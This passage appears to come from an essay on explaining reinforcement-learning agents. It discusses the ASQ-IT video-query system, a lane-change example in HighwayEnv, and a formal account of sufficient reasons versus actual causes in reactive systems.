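None of these methods explains why the agent changed lanes in clip 3–5. The sufficient reason for the match includes the car ahead only because the query mentions it. The agent might have moved to overtake a slow car, since HighwayEnv's default reward increases with speed. That reward also includes a small bonus for keeping right, so if Lane 3 is the right-hand lane, the clip also fits an agent that moved for the bonus and would have done so on an open road.

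The Frogger agent's puzzling downward moves illustrate the same gap. A clip that matches F(action-down ∧ clear-above) shows the frog moving down when the space above it is clear, which the user already knew from the query. Amitai and colleagues do not report a cause for these moves.

Amitai and colleagues nevertheless call ASQ-IT an explanation system. Drawing on social-science work that treats explanation as a dialogue, they argue that users come to understand an agent by forming hypotheses and testing them with further queries. One participant in their fault-finding study first guessed that the car crashed because it was trying to catch up with faster traffic. After nine queries and 72 clips, none of which explained the fault on its own, the participant "noticed the pattern" and named the exact trigger.

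That planted fault, however, consisted of two of the system's own predicates. A real agent's behaviour may be caused by something that no predicate describes, such as a small difference in speed, or by how the agent was trained. In those cases, queries can show when the behaviour occurs but not what causes it.

Comparing searches can still rule out some causes. For the lane change, a user could search for moves from Lane 1 to Lane 3 and compare how often the agent makes them with a car ahead and on an open road. If the rates are similar, the slow car is probably not the reason. If they differ, the cause could still be something that tends to accompany a car ahead, such as heavier traffic. If the simulator can start from a chosen state, the user could test the cause more directly by removing the car from frame 3, running the same policy again, and checking whether the agent still changes lanes.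 This test changes the situation and keeps the policy, whereas training a counterfactual policy does the opposite.

*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) makes this kind of reasoning exact for systems with a complete finite model. It looks for sufficient reasons only among the system's inputs. In its example, a program controls two users' access to a resource, and once user 1 has made a request, user 2 can never get access. Both users make a request at every step, so user 2 waits forever. Given only the trace and the formula "user 2 never gets access", the sufficient reason is that user 2 has no access at any step, which repeats the formula. With the model, the reason is that user 1 made a request at the first step.

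For a driving agent, the inputs would be the movements of the other cars, and the model would have to cover both the policy and the simulator. With continuous positions and a neural network, an exact calculation is far from feasible. A sufficient reason also differs from an actual cause. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe use a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw a rock at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Either throw would have been sufficient to break the bottle, but only Suzy's actually broke it.

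Amitai and colleagues also suggest adding methods that explain single decisions. A saliency map highlights the parts of the image that influence the agent's choice, and reward decomposition shows how much each component of the reward contributes to that choice. Reward decomposition suits the lane change particularly well because it could show whether speed or keeping right counted for more in frame 3. However, it requires access to the reward and to the agent's estimates of future reward, whereas ASQ-IT treats the agent as a black box. The researchers have not yet combined ASQ-IT with these methods.
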